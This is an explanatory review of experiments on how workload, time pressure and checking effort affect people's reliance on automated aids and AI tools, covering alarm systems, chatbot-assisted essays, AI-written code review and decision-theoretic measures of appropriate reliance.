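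Students made more trips to the cart when the tone sounded more often. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that the students had responded to the alarm rate and ignored the aid's behaviour. But students in every group answered nearly all the tones (97% on average), whichever errors the aid tended to make, so more tones automatically meant more trips.

To explain this, Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learns from rewards. When the model finds a full cart, it becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led there, especially the most recent ones. An empty cart brings neither a reward nor an explicit penalty. Since the tone was right more often than not in every version, the model kept learning to wait for it and respond to it. The model closely reproduced the number of trips after a tone, although Zuniga and colleagues don't describe testing it on new data.

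Answering every tone was also sensible. If a trip to the other window took two seconds and lost 6 minerals of drilling, a possible gain of 100 would make it worthwhile even if only 7% of tones were correct. If those two seconds were worth 80 minerals, reliability would matter, because students should then answer a tone that was right 90% of the time and ignore one that was right 60% of the time. If the time were worth even more, they should ignore both. Being busier could therefore make people pay more or less attention to reliability, as the value-of-time calculation for checking an aid also suggested.

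The students' behaviour when there was no tone is harder to defend. The most cautious version gave no tone for a third of the ready carts, so the students using it had more reason to go and look without one, but they didn't do so detectably more often than the others. They may not have realised how many carts they were missing, because the game didn't display this. The evidence is also weak. The number of these unprompted trips had a standard deviation of about 39 within the groups, and with about 15 students in each group, a difference of 20 trips between two groups could easily have gone undetected. Zuniga and colleagues didn't vary workload, so their results can't show whether being busy would have made the students less responsive.

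### When there is no time to check

A heavier load could strengthen the link between reliability and reliance, by forcing people to judge alarms by how often they have been right. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, predicted something close to this. In their four experiments, a total of 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system, alongside at least one other task. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were genuine.

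In the first experiment, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was genuine. When half or fewer of the alarms were genuine, most participants left many of them unanswered. This is often called the cry-wolf effect.

People who closely track an aid's reliability can make worse decisions than people who don't. In earlier studies of uncertain alarms, some people matched probabilities, which means they responded to about 70% of alarms if 70% were genuine. Suppose that responding to a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a genuine one, and that people can't tell genuine alarms from false ones. Someone who matches makes the right choice for 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of alarms, whereas someone who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to every alarm would do the same if 90% were genuine, and so would appear less sensitive to reliability while making better decisions.

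In the second experiment, participants could check alarms against other data, but checking took time away from a concurrent task. They ignored far fewer alarms. This benefit remained in the third experiment, where each check took more effort. The fourth experiment instead added another concurrent task. Manzey and colleagues expected busier participants to check less, respond directly to more alarms when most were genuine, and ignore more alarms when most were false.

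Suppose 10% of one system's alarms are genuine and 90% of another's are. An operator with time to check 100 alarms from each would act on 10 from the first and 90 from the second. An operator with no time to check may ignore all 100 from the first and act on all 100 from the second, so the difference in alarms acted on grows from 80 to 100. The operator who can't check makes more mistakes, missing 10 real problems with the first system and acting on 10 false alarms with the second, but relies more on what they know about each system's reliability.

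The extra task led participants to ignore more alarms, so the chance to check protected them less against the cry-wolf effect. In this case, being busier made people follow a poor aid less. This evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, so it is weaker than a test of both loads in one experiment. People can also usually dismiss alarms without effort. In Daly's task, rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it, and the extra load made people rely more on the aid they distrusted.

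## Does workload raise reliance on AI advice that takes effort to check?

Someone who doubts a warning light can usually look at a gauge, but a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may have to go back through the patient's history and test results, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis. In 2017 David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who study clinical software, used the term "verification complexity" for the difficulty of checking an aid's output. This difficulty varies a lot even within one job. A programmer can test a short function by running it, but may need to understand a whole system to tell whether a larger change is safe.

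Lyell and Coiera reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias even among people with only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis and the aid's answers were hard to verify. But in the flight simulation described in the previous section, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures efficiently. People may therefore neglect to check an aid when checking is hard, just as they do when they have a second task.

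Under the checking rule, the value of time at which an 11-second check stops being worthwhile is less than half that for a 5-second check. As people get busier, they should therefore stop checking the advice that takes longer to check first. But the source of the workload may matter, because a short deadline makes each minute more valuable but lets a person give the task their full attention, whereas a second task divides their attention.

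### Shorter deadlines

Several recent experiments with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have varied the deadline. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the rest four. The researchers recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes and divided the work into steps. An LLM then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the AI-assisted parts by hand. The offloading score is the share of steps that the AI saved, so a developer who took 100 steps and would have needed 150 without AI scores 50/150, or 33%.

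Developers with one hour scored 45% on average, compared with 31% for those with four hours (p = .018). The one-hour group reused the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it in 16%, compared with 23%. Judging by the averages, each AI-assisted step replaced about six manual steps under either deadline, so the one-hour group scored higher mainly because they used AI more often, in 16% of their steps instead of 10%.

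This is weaker evidence about deadlines than it seems, because Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their score. They assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, and took the expected difference as a sign that the score works. More familiar measures didn't differ significantly between the groups. AI wrote 15% of the hurried developers' code and 5% of the others' (p = .072), and the two groups rated their workload almost the same. The score also measures only how much work the AI saved, so it doesn't show whether hurried developers accepted more mistakes.

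Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution that the company had caused. Participants had seven documents to draw on, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. They could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout or not at all. The table shows the average essay scores, which rewarded valid arguments and good use of sources.

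| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Early access to the chatbot seemed to help people who were short of time and hold back people who weren't. Overall, the evidence that the effect of access depended on the deadline was strong (p < .001), but no group with the chatbot differed significantly from the group without it at either deadline.

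There is no sign in the essays that hurried people took more from the chatbot. Among those who had it throughout, 64% of the 10-minute group and 85% of the 30-minute group wrote essays that shared wording with its answers. In those essays, the shared words made up about half the text at both deadlines. However, people with 30 minutes had more time to ask questions, and texts about the same documents will share some words anyway. Some kinds of reliance also can't be measured by shared wording. About a third of the people who had early access and 10 minutes used the chatbot mainly to summarise the documents, and someone who reads a summary instead of the documents relies heavily on it even if none of its words appear in the essay.

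Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so they couldn't measure whether people catch its mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a chatbot hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants could consult it while answering reasoning questions adapted from a test known for its tempting wrong answers. In the first experiment, an accurate chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with no chatbot, and a faulty one lowered it by 15.

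Shaw and Nave added time pressure in their second experiment, expecting it to increase reliance. An accurate chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, and a faulty one did harm with or without time pressure. So people accept wrong answers even when they have time to think, but this result doesn't by itself show that hurrying makes them less critical.

Most earlier experiments on time pressure asked people to choose between fixed options. Padmakumar and colleagues cite several as evidence that time pressure increases reliance, including a 2025 study by Hua, Hancock and Carragher in which people matched faces. Zhi and colleagues mention two others, by Cao and colleagues (2023) and Swaroop and colleagues (2024), but doubt that agreeing with a recommendation involves the same process as writing an essay. Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles and found that time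 pressure changed which forms of AI assistance were most useful.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had earlier varied time pressure and an aid's reliability in a simulated luggage-screening task. In one experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the X-ray image, and halving their time made them less accurate with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after their own inspection, and time pressure reduced accuracy only for those without an aid. Under both levels of time pressure, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, though they would have matched it if the deadline had made them simply follow its advice.

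### A second task

In Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), *Offloading under cognitive load*, people followed several moving targets among other moving objects on a screen. They first did this alone, then could hand over as many targets as they liked to an algorithm, and they handed over some. Checking the algorithm saves no effort, because the only way to see whether it is still following the right object is to follow that object too. But the task was demanding throughout, so the experiment shows that people will offload work when they are busy without showing whether they offload more than they would on a less demanding task.

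A later study in the same line of research, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, comes closer to testing that. People offloaded more when they had another task they could do with the attention they saved. They also offloaded more when they knew what the algorithm could do.

This seems to conflict with Patton's warehouse experiment, where making a second task harder barely changed how often students chose the aid. But her students had packages to match at both levels of difficulty, and making an existing task harder may not give people a new use for their attention the way adding a second task does. The bonus task was also optional, so it was as much an opportunity as a burden.

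In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines with software that was supposed to warn them about prescribing errors. They overlooked errors when the software gave no warning and acted on some wrong warnings, but neither interruptions nor more complex prescribing tasks made these mistakes more common. This gives less support than one might expect to a common claim in medicine that other work makes clinicians miss an aid's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, for example, lists concurrent tasks among the conditions under which people are least likely to catch the errors of an imperfect decision aid.

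An interruption may be too mild a test of workload, though. Once it ends, the person can check the prescription with full attention, which someone with a continuous second task can't do.

The greater complexity probably did make participants busier. In 2018 Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Coiera reported an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed for cases of varying complexity, with software warnings that were correct, incorrect or absent. Complex cases raised the students' cognitive load, a measure close to workload. But when the warnings were incorrect or absent, students who missed errors had a lower load than students who caught them, probably because catching an error takes effort. A high load can therefore be a sign that someone is checking. A researcher who only correlated load with missed errors might wrongly conclude that giving clinicians more to do makes them more careful.

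A lower workload can be misleading in the same way. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. An aid can therefore make work feel easier partly because people stop doing the reasoning that would expose its mistakes.

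### When following the advice is the hard part

In the experiments so far, accepting advice has usually been easier than checking it. Clinical reminders, however, often take more effort to follow than to dismiss. A doctor can dismiss a vaccine reminder with a click, but following it may mean talking to the patient and placing an order.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, and the typical clinician accepted 19% of them. Clinicians with more appointments or more patients per year were neither more nor less likely to accept a reminder. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for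 each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

The lack of an effect from the number of appointments is weak evidence about workload, because a full-time clinician has more appointments in a year than a part-time one but may have just as long for each.

Extra reminders could lower the acceptance rate because clinicians lack time, not because their attitude to the reminders changes. A clinician with time to act on one reminder per appointment will accept one in three when there are three, and one in four when there are four. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per appointment. If clinicians always followed the same number, a rise from 2.2 to 3.2 would cut the acceptance rate by 31%, and a rise from 3.2 to 4.2 would cut it by 24%. Ancker and colleagues estimated a 30% cut (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), which fits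 this well. So clinicians who received more reminders may have followed about as many per appointment as anyone else. The extra reminders may also have been less useful, since the study compared different clinicians with different patients.

The same clinicians also received about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. They accepted fewer than 1% of them, a rate already too low for a heavier workload to reduce much.

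Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed time pressure and too much information for their fatigue with alerts. They typically dismissed badly timed alerts quickly, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. But they valued alerts that saved them time or meant they had less to remember. This suggests that a busy person's response to an alert depends on whether it adds to or reduces their work.

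Chatbots also require work before they give any help. According to *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), much of the mental effort of doing a task with AI goes into writing the prompt, and reading the response can take considerable effort too. This effort may be one reason why, in Zhi and colleagues' study, 38% of the people who had 10 minutes, with the chatbot available only for the last third of that time, often couldn't use it effectively.

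People may not notice when this effort cancels out the benefit. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion* overestimated how much time AI saved them, perhaps because the work felt easier. A person in a hurry could therefore save less time than they expected by using a chatbot.

### More code than reviewers can read

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged. If AI helps developers write more code, their colleagues have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

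By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how reviewing changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
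|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Like the clinicians who received more reminders, reviewers seem to have done about the same amount of the more demanding work while the number of items grew.

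This is good evidence that each change got less human review as the volume rose, but much weaker evidence that individual reviewers chose to rely on AI because they were busy. The company was introducing AI reviewers at the same time, and late in the study it began to let some changes skip human review. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and there was no similar company without the target for comparison. An approval without comment doesn't show that nobody read the code either, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

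Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After the target was set, those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The overall decline in reviewing therefore looks more like a response to volume, or to the company's new procedures, than a sign that reviewers trusted AI's code more than their colleagues'. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the label may have gone to different kinds of work.

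He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. They also point out that it is a poor measure of quality once approval has become easier. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly, which may mean that the missing reviews would rarely have caught anything important. But reverts are a crude measure. If human review prevents one revert for every 200 pull requests it covers, reducing coverage from 89% to 68% would add only about one revert per 1,000 pull requests, which other changes at the company could easily hide. Many faults also never lead to a revert, or are discovered only after months.

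Public code shows a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in the open-source projects it examined closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviews were rarest, at under 30%, for the group the paper calls "fleet operators". But even in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests, people reviewed only about half of that group's work.

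## Is heavier reliance under load a mistake?

In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people with several tasks overlooked automation failures that people with only the monitoring task caught easily. The signs of a failure were on the screen and took no special skill to notice. Results like this are the reason for calling heavier reliance under load a bias, since busy people seem to accept mistakes they could have caught. Daly's participants, for instance, accepted more recommendations when busy, even after reading that a cyberattack had made the software less reliable. In safety-critical work, the harm from a single uncaught error can also outweigh years of small time savings.

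The main reply is that someone who could catch any one error may not be able to catch them all and still do their other work. A pilot who stays on course and manages the fuel but misses a few malfunctions may do better overall than one who catches every malfunction but neglects those tasks. In that case the missed malfunctions result from a good policy, much as leaving the autopilot off could be the best policy in Kirlik's model. An experimenter who scores only how people perform when the aid fails will count the errors they miss by not checking, but not the time they save.

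Relying more on automation under load can be reasonable if it frees time for other tasks, but this argument can excuse almost any error unless someone measures what people did with that time. To judge whether the reliance was a mistake, a researcher has to measure performance on all the tasks, decide in advance how serious an error on each one would be, and establish what people could have known about the aid. Someone who has seen software get 200 cases right has little reason to doubt the next one, even if an update has just broken the software, so accepting a wrong answer would be a mistake only in hindsight.

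The most direct test would be to make some busy people check more often than they would choose to, then compare their total scores with everyone else's. If the extra checking raised the total, the others had been checking too little. The workload experiments described so far didn't include such a group.

### Moray's optimal rate of looking

Neville Moray made a similar argument about "complacency", the usual word for monitoring an aid too little. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argued that "too little" can only be judged against an optimal rate of looking. In his terms, someone who looks less often than that is complacent, someone who looks more often is sceptical, and someone who looks at the optimal rate is "eutactic".

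Missed failures alone can't show whether a person is complacent. If a pilot's other tasks make it best to glance at a gauge every 30 seconds, and each fault shows for only 10 seconds, a pilot who keeps to that schedule will still miss two-thirds of the faults. By Moray's standard, the 1993 experiments showed that people detected failures poorly but not that they were complacent, because there was no optimal checking rate to compare theirs with.

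The model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was an attempt to supply one, and its results pointed to inefficient monitoring rather than growing complacency.

One objection to Moray is that the values needed to calculate the optimal rate of looking are rarely known outside the laboratory. They include how often the aid fails, how long the signs of a failure stay visible, how much harm a miss does and what else the person could do with the time. A researcher who chooses these values afterwards can make almost any rate seem optimal.

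Some tasks have a clear standard for sufficient checking. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a process-control simulation with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers measured what share of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each person looked up. People checked too little, though those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

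This avoids having to calculate an optimal rate, but it treats full verification as the ideal, which is right only when there is no better use for the time. The effect of training doesn't prove that the other group made a mistake, since they hadn't had the same reason to doubt the aid. A stronger objection may be that people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. By Moray's standard, they would still be monitoring well if they looked often enough.

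### Comparing a pair with its best possible performance

Another way to judge reliance is to calculate how well a person and an aid could do together, then see how far short they fall. Bartlett and McCarley did this in the experiments with blue and orange dots. The aid had a sensitivity of 3, and participants working alone had a sensitivity of about 2. If the two make errors independently, the best possible sensitivity for the pair is

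$$\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$$

The table converts this to accuracy and compares it with the results of the first experiment.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 84% |
| Participants with the aid | 90% |
| The aid alone | 93% |
| Ideal combination | 96% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done better by copying its answer every time. They moved their thresholds towards its answer, but by less than they should have. Their overall sensitivity was closest to that of someone who defers to the aid on a random 93% of cases, a rate equal to the aid's reliability. They probably weren't doing exactly that, because the aid's answers swayed them much less than this strategy predicts.

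Workload can't explain the shortfall. Participants had no other task, and each image stayed on the screen until they answered. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they found out after every image whether their answer was correct. The aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but participants in a second experiment benefited about as much from the aid without that information. Those in a third gained or lost five points for each answer and still did no better than the aid.

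Similar studies suggest that this isn't limited to coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper and colleagues, 2022) found that people used an aid suboptimally. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), aided performance was again closest to the least efficient models. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) found that aids with reliabilities of 85% and 96% improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, although people in other studies had fallen well short of the best possible performance. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together, and interpreted this as strong disuse of the aid.

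If people with time to spare rely too little on a good aid, becoming busier could improve their decisions by making them follow it more. In the dot task, following the aid every time would have raised accuracy from 90% to 93%. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, relying more on the aids that were right only 60% of the time would have been harmful, because students did much better than those aids. Whether heavier reliance is a mistake therefore depends on how good the aid is and how well people were using it before.

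### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong cases

A person can use an aid badly by accepting too much of its advice, or by accepting the right amount but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems.

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. But if most of their errors come from the person accepting the AI's wrong answers, the person seems to rely on it too much.

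Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to pay off. To measure the loss from departing from it, they use four scores:

- $R$, the score of the ideal decision-maker
- $R_0$, the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
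- $R_m$, the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does
- $B$, the real person's score

Subtracting $R_0$ from $R$ gives the most that the pair can gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. The two losses are shares of that gain:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

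Suppose a weld inspector's first impression differs from an aid's answer on 200 welds. The aid is right on 90 of the 100 ordinary welds but only 40 of the 100 with an unusual shape. Each weld is either cracked or sound, so the inspector's first impression is right whenever the aid is wrong.

The best policy is to follow the aid on ordinary welds and overrule it on unusual ones, which gives 90 + 60 = 150 right answers. Always following the aid gives 130, so the pair can gain at most 20. The appropriate reliance level is 50%.

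The next table compares three ways of working. A careful inspector follows the aid on 90 ordinary welds and 10 unusual ones, while an inspector who rushes the checks follows it on 90 ordinary and 70 unusual ones. Neither can tell which of the aid's answers are right within either type of weld.

| | Careful checks | Rushed checks | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 50% | 80% | 100% |
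| Share of the aid's wrong answers accepted | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Right answers out of 200 | 140 | 128 | 130 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Discrimination loss | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Time spent checking | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | None |

The careful inspector relies on the aid at exactly the right rate, but loses half of the possible gain by following it on some of the wrong welds. The rushed inspector has the same discrimination loss and also follows the aid too often. Cases like this produce contradictory conclusions, because the rushed inspector accepts 73% of the aid's wrong answers but would get two more welds right by accepting all of its answers.

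The share of the automation's wrong answers that an inspector accepts is a poor measure of harm. When a careful inspector stops checking, that share rises from 21% to 100%, but the number of right answers falls by only 10 out of 200.

### What could the person have known?

These figures assume that the inspector can see the shape of a weld but cannot tell which of the aid's individual answers are wrong. An inspector with hindsight would follow the aid on exactly the 130 welds where it was right and score 200. By that benchmark, the appropriate reliance level would be 65%, and the careful inspector would seem to rely on the aid too little, but only because the benchmark uses information that inspector didn't have.

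When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, researchers can't directly observe how often the AI is right about cases of exactly that kind. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker already knew each observed combination of information and outcome. They acknowledge that this overstates the best achievable score, but report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious method that grouped similar cases.

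"A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance" applies its framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than they should have, which would usually count as over-reliance, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following the AI on the wrong questions hurt it much more.

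In another study, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Their own judgements could add little to the AI's, and almost every group did worse than the AI alone. People did better when they were told how accurate the AI was than when the words behind its answer were highlighted. The reliance losses were similar, so the improvement came from choosing better when to follow the AI.

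The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's first.

None of these comparisons was between light and heavy workloads. Applying the framework to an experiment that compared them would show whether busy people follow an aid too often or become worse at choosing when to follow it. Either change could produce the same number of accepted errors.

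### When accepting everything is the better policy

Guo and colleagues score decisions only by the answer chosen and the truth, so their framework leaves out the time spent deciding. The inspector who stops checking therefore scores worse and gets no credit for the time saved.

As under the checking rule, careful checking can be the worse choice when the inspector has other work to do. It gives 10 more right answers than accepting everything but takes 20 minutes, so accepting everything is better if the other work would prevent more than one equally serious error every two minutes.

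Rushed checking is a worse choice than accepting everything, however little the time is worth, because it takes five minutes and gives two fewer right answers. An inspector who keeps checking under pressure may look more responsible than one who stops, but may do worse on both the welds and their other work.

Even at the busiest times, accepting all of the aid's answers is a mistake if the inspector can tell where it is likely to be wrong without spending extra time. Suppose the inspector can recognise unusual welds at a glance and knows that the aid does badly on them. The best policy is then to follow the aid on ordinary welds and their own first impression on unusual ones, which gives 150 right answers without any checking. Accepting everything may still be the best available policy for an inspector who has had no chance to learn where the aid goes wrong.

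### People often fall short with time to spare

The strongest evidence that people do not use aids optimally comes from tasks with little or no time pressure. According to Patton, people working with an aid are often less accurate than the aid alone because they fail to recognise its correct recommendations. The dot experiments are especially hard to explain as a sensible saving of time or effort, because copying the aid would have taken less work than judging the images and led to fewer errors.

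Leaving a helpful aid off can be just as hard to defend. In Patton's ship experiment, people who did badly on their own were no more likely than others to switch on a helpful aid. Kirlik's defence of his pilots, that engaging an aid takes effort, doesn't apply here because this aid took almost none.

These participants may have had some excuses for using their aids badly. Bartlett and McCarley told theirs to use their "own best judgement", which may have discouraged them from simply copying the aid. Patton's participants may not have seen how much the aid helped. People in short experiments may also care more about doing the task themselves than about getting a few extra answers right. But if people use an aid badly even when they have time, they are unlikely to find exactly the right balance when they are busy.

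Most of these failures involve too little reliance, so they don't show that busy people rely too much. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that people adjust in roughly the right direction, since they accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier or correct answers paid more. Most plausibly, people respond to effort and stakes but often end up well short of the best policy. Heavier reliance under load could then be a sensible adjustment that is too large or too small.

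### Avoiding effort

Someone may also follow an aid because checking it is tiring, even if checking would take nothing away from other work. Wouter Kool and colleagues studied this kind of motive, without using automation, in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). In one task, people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards that gave them simple judgements to make about numbers. One deck made them switch between two kinds of judgement more often, and people tended to choose the other deck.

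Across six experiments, Kool and colleagues found that people preferred the less demanding option. Avoiding errors, saving time and reaching a goal faster didn't fully explain the preference, and some people showed it without noticing that the options differed in difficulty. Incentives also affected the preference, so people seem to weigh effort against reward to some extent.

Relying more on automation to save effort isn't necessarily a mistake, even though it doesn't aim for the best performance, because a person can reasonably accept a slightly worse result in exchange for less strain. But a tired doctor who skips a check may be making a trade that suits the doctor and not the patient. Whether that counts as misuse depends on whether we judge it by the doctor's interests or the patient's.

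Treating effort as a reason to skip checks creates the same problem as treating time as one, because a researcher can explain any skipped check by assuming that it felt hard enough. Researchers could measure effort separately by finding out how much people with nothing else to do must be paid to make one more check. If busy people skip checks that are worth more than that payment plus the value of the time, effort can't fully account for their behaviour.

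Someone who skipped checks to do well on every task should start checking again when the other work ends, but someone who was avoiding effort may not. Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias among people with only one task, mostly where advice was hard to verify. This fits effort avoidance, but those people may have tried to check the advice and failed.

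## What makes an aid worth using when the operator is busy?

A designer usually can't make an operator less busy, but can make an aid quicker to set up, easier to check or easier to accept. These changes don't all help in the same way, and some also lead people to accept more of the aid's mistakes.

### How quickly must an aid switch on?

Kirlik proposed using his model before anyone builds an aid, to find the longest setup time at which switching it on would still pay. He thought that doing this would almost surely have produced a better autopilot for his helicopter crews. For a pilot who would otherwise fly by hand throughout, rearranging the earlier inequality gives a limit of

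$$\frac{E - g}{P + g}$$

seconds, where $E$ is the length of a typing session, $P$ is the penalty for each second of delay and $g$ is the average reward from always flying by hand. Weaker pilots would otherwise leave the autopilot on throughout, so their limit depends on what they gain by flying by hand between sessions. The table gives the limits for three pilots, with typing sessions and gaps as long as before.

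| Pilot's flying compared with the autopilot | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as good | 7.0 s | 2.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 1.4 times as good | 7.9 s | 2.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Twice as good | 5.3 s | 2.3 s | 1.3 s |

An autopilot meant for all three pilots would have to engage within about 5 seconds if commands can wait and about 1 second if they are urgent. The designer should aim well below these limits, because a pilot gains nothing by switching at the limit, and the model leaves out effort. If the penalty for delay is unknown, the designer can calculate the limit for a range of penalties, as in the table.

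Making the autopilot fly worse may even be worthwhile if it then engages faster. Suppose the pilot could press one button to hold the current heading instead of marking a destination on a map. This version engages in 1 second but earns only 0.6 units per second. With a penalty of 2, the middle pilot in the table would average about 1.15 by using it for each typing session, compared with 1.12 by flying by hand and 0.85 by switching to the original autopilot, which takes 8 seconds to engage.

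### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

Once an aid is running, the main burden is checking it. An ordinary alarm looks the same whether a fault is almost certain or barely more likely than usual, so a careful operator has to check every one. A likelihood alarm has at least two levels, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. A busy operator could then act on red alarms immediately and check only the amber ones.

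Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 with only four participants and concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks. However, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) lists the 1988 study among those that found no benefit for attention over ordinary alarms.

Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment in which 60 people calculated and ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected a container every 8 seconds. Both kinds of alarm system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The likelihood version split these into 16 red alarms, 14 of them genuine, and 52 amber warnings. Half the participants could check a container by counting marks in a picture before deciding whether to repair it.

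| What participants did | Ordinary alarms | Amber warnings | Red alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when they couldn't check | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked, when they could | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when they could check | 1% | 1% | 63% |

At these rates, people would make about 54 checks per 100 containers with likelihood alarms and 63 with ordinary ones. People with likelihood alarms also completed more orders than those with ordinary alarms (p = .011). They made fewer wrong decisions about containers when they couldn't check, but the two groups made about the same number when they could.

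Acting on red alarms without checking was probably sensible. Participants earned 1.5 points for an order and lost 2 for a wrong decision about a container. One red alarm in eight was false, so participants who repaired without checking lost 0.25 points per red alarm on average. Assuming an order took 10 seconds, each second was worth 0.15 points, and checking a red alarm was worthwhile only if it took less than about 1.7 seconds. If an alert were equally likely to be false or genuine, a check would be worthwhile if it took less than about 6.7 seconds. People who know how likely an alert is to be genuine can therefore use their checking time where it helps most.

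The abstract also says that being able to check reduced the number of orders only among people with ordinary alarms, but the test for this difference between the alarm systems showed no sign of it (F = 0.35). Everyone did both tasks throughout, so we can't tell whether likelihood alarms help more as workload rises. Checking also always gave a definite answer, which it rarely does in a real plant.

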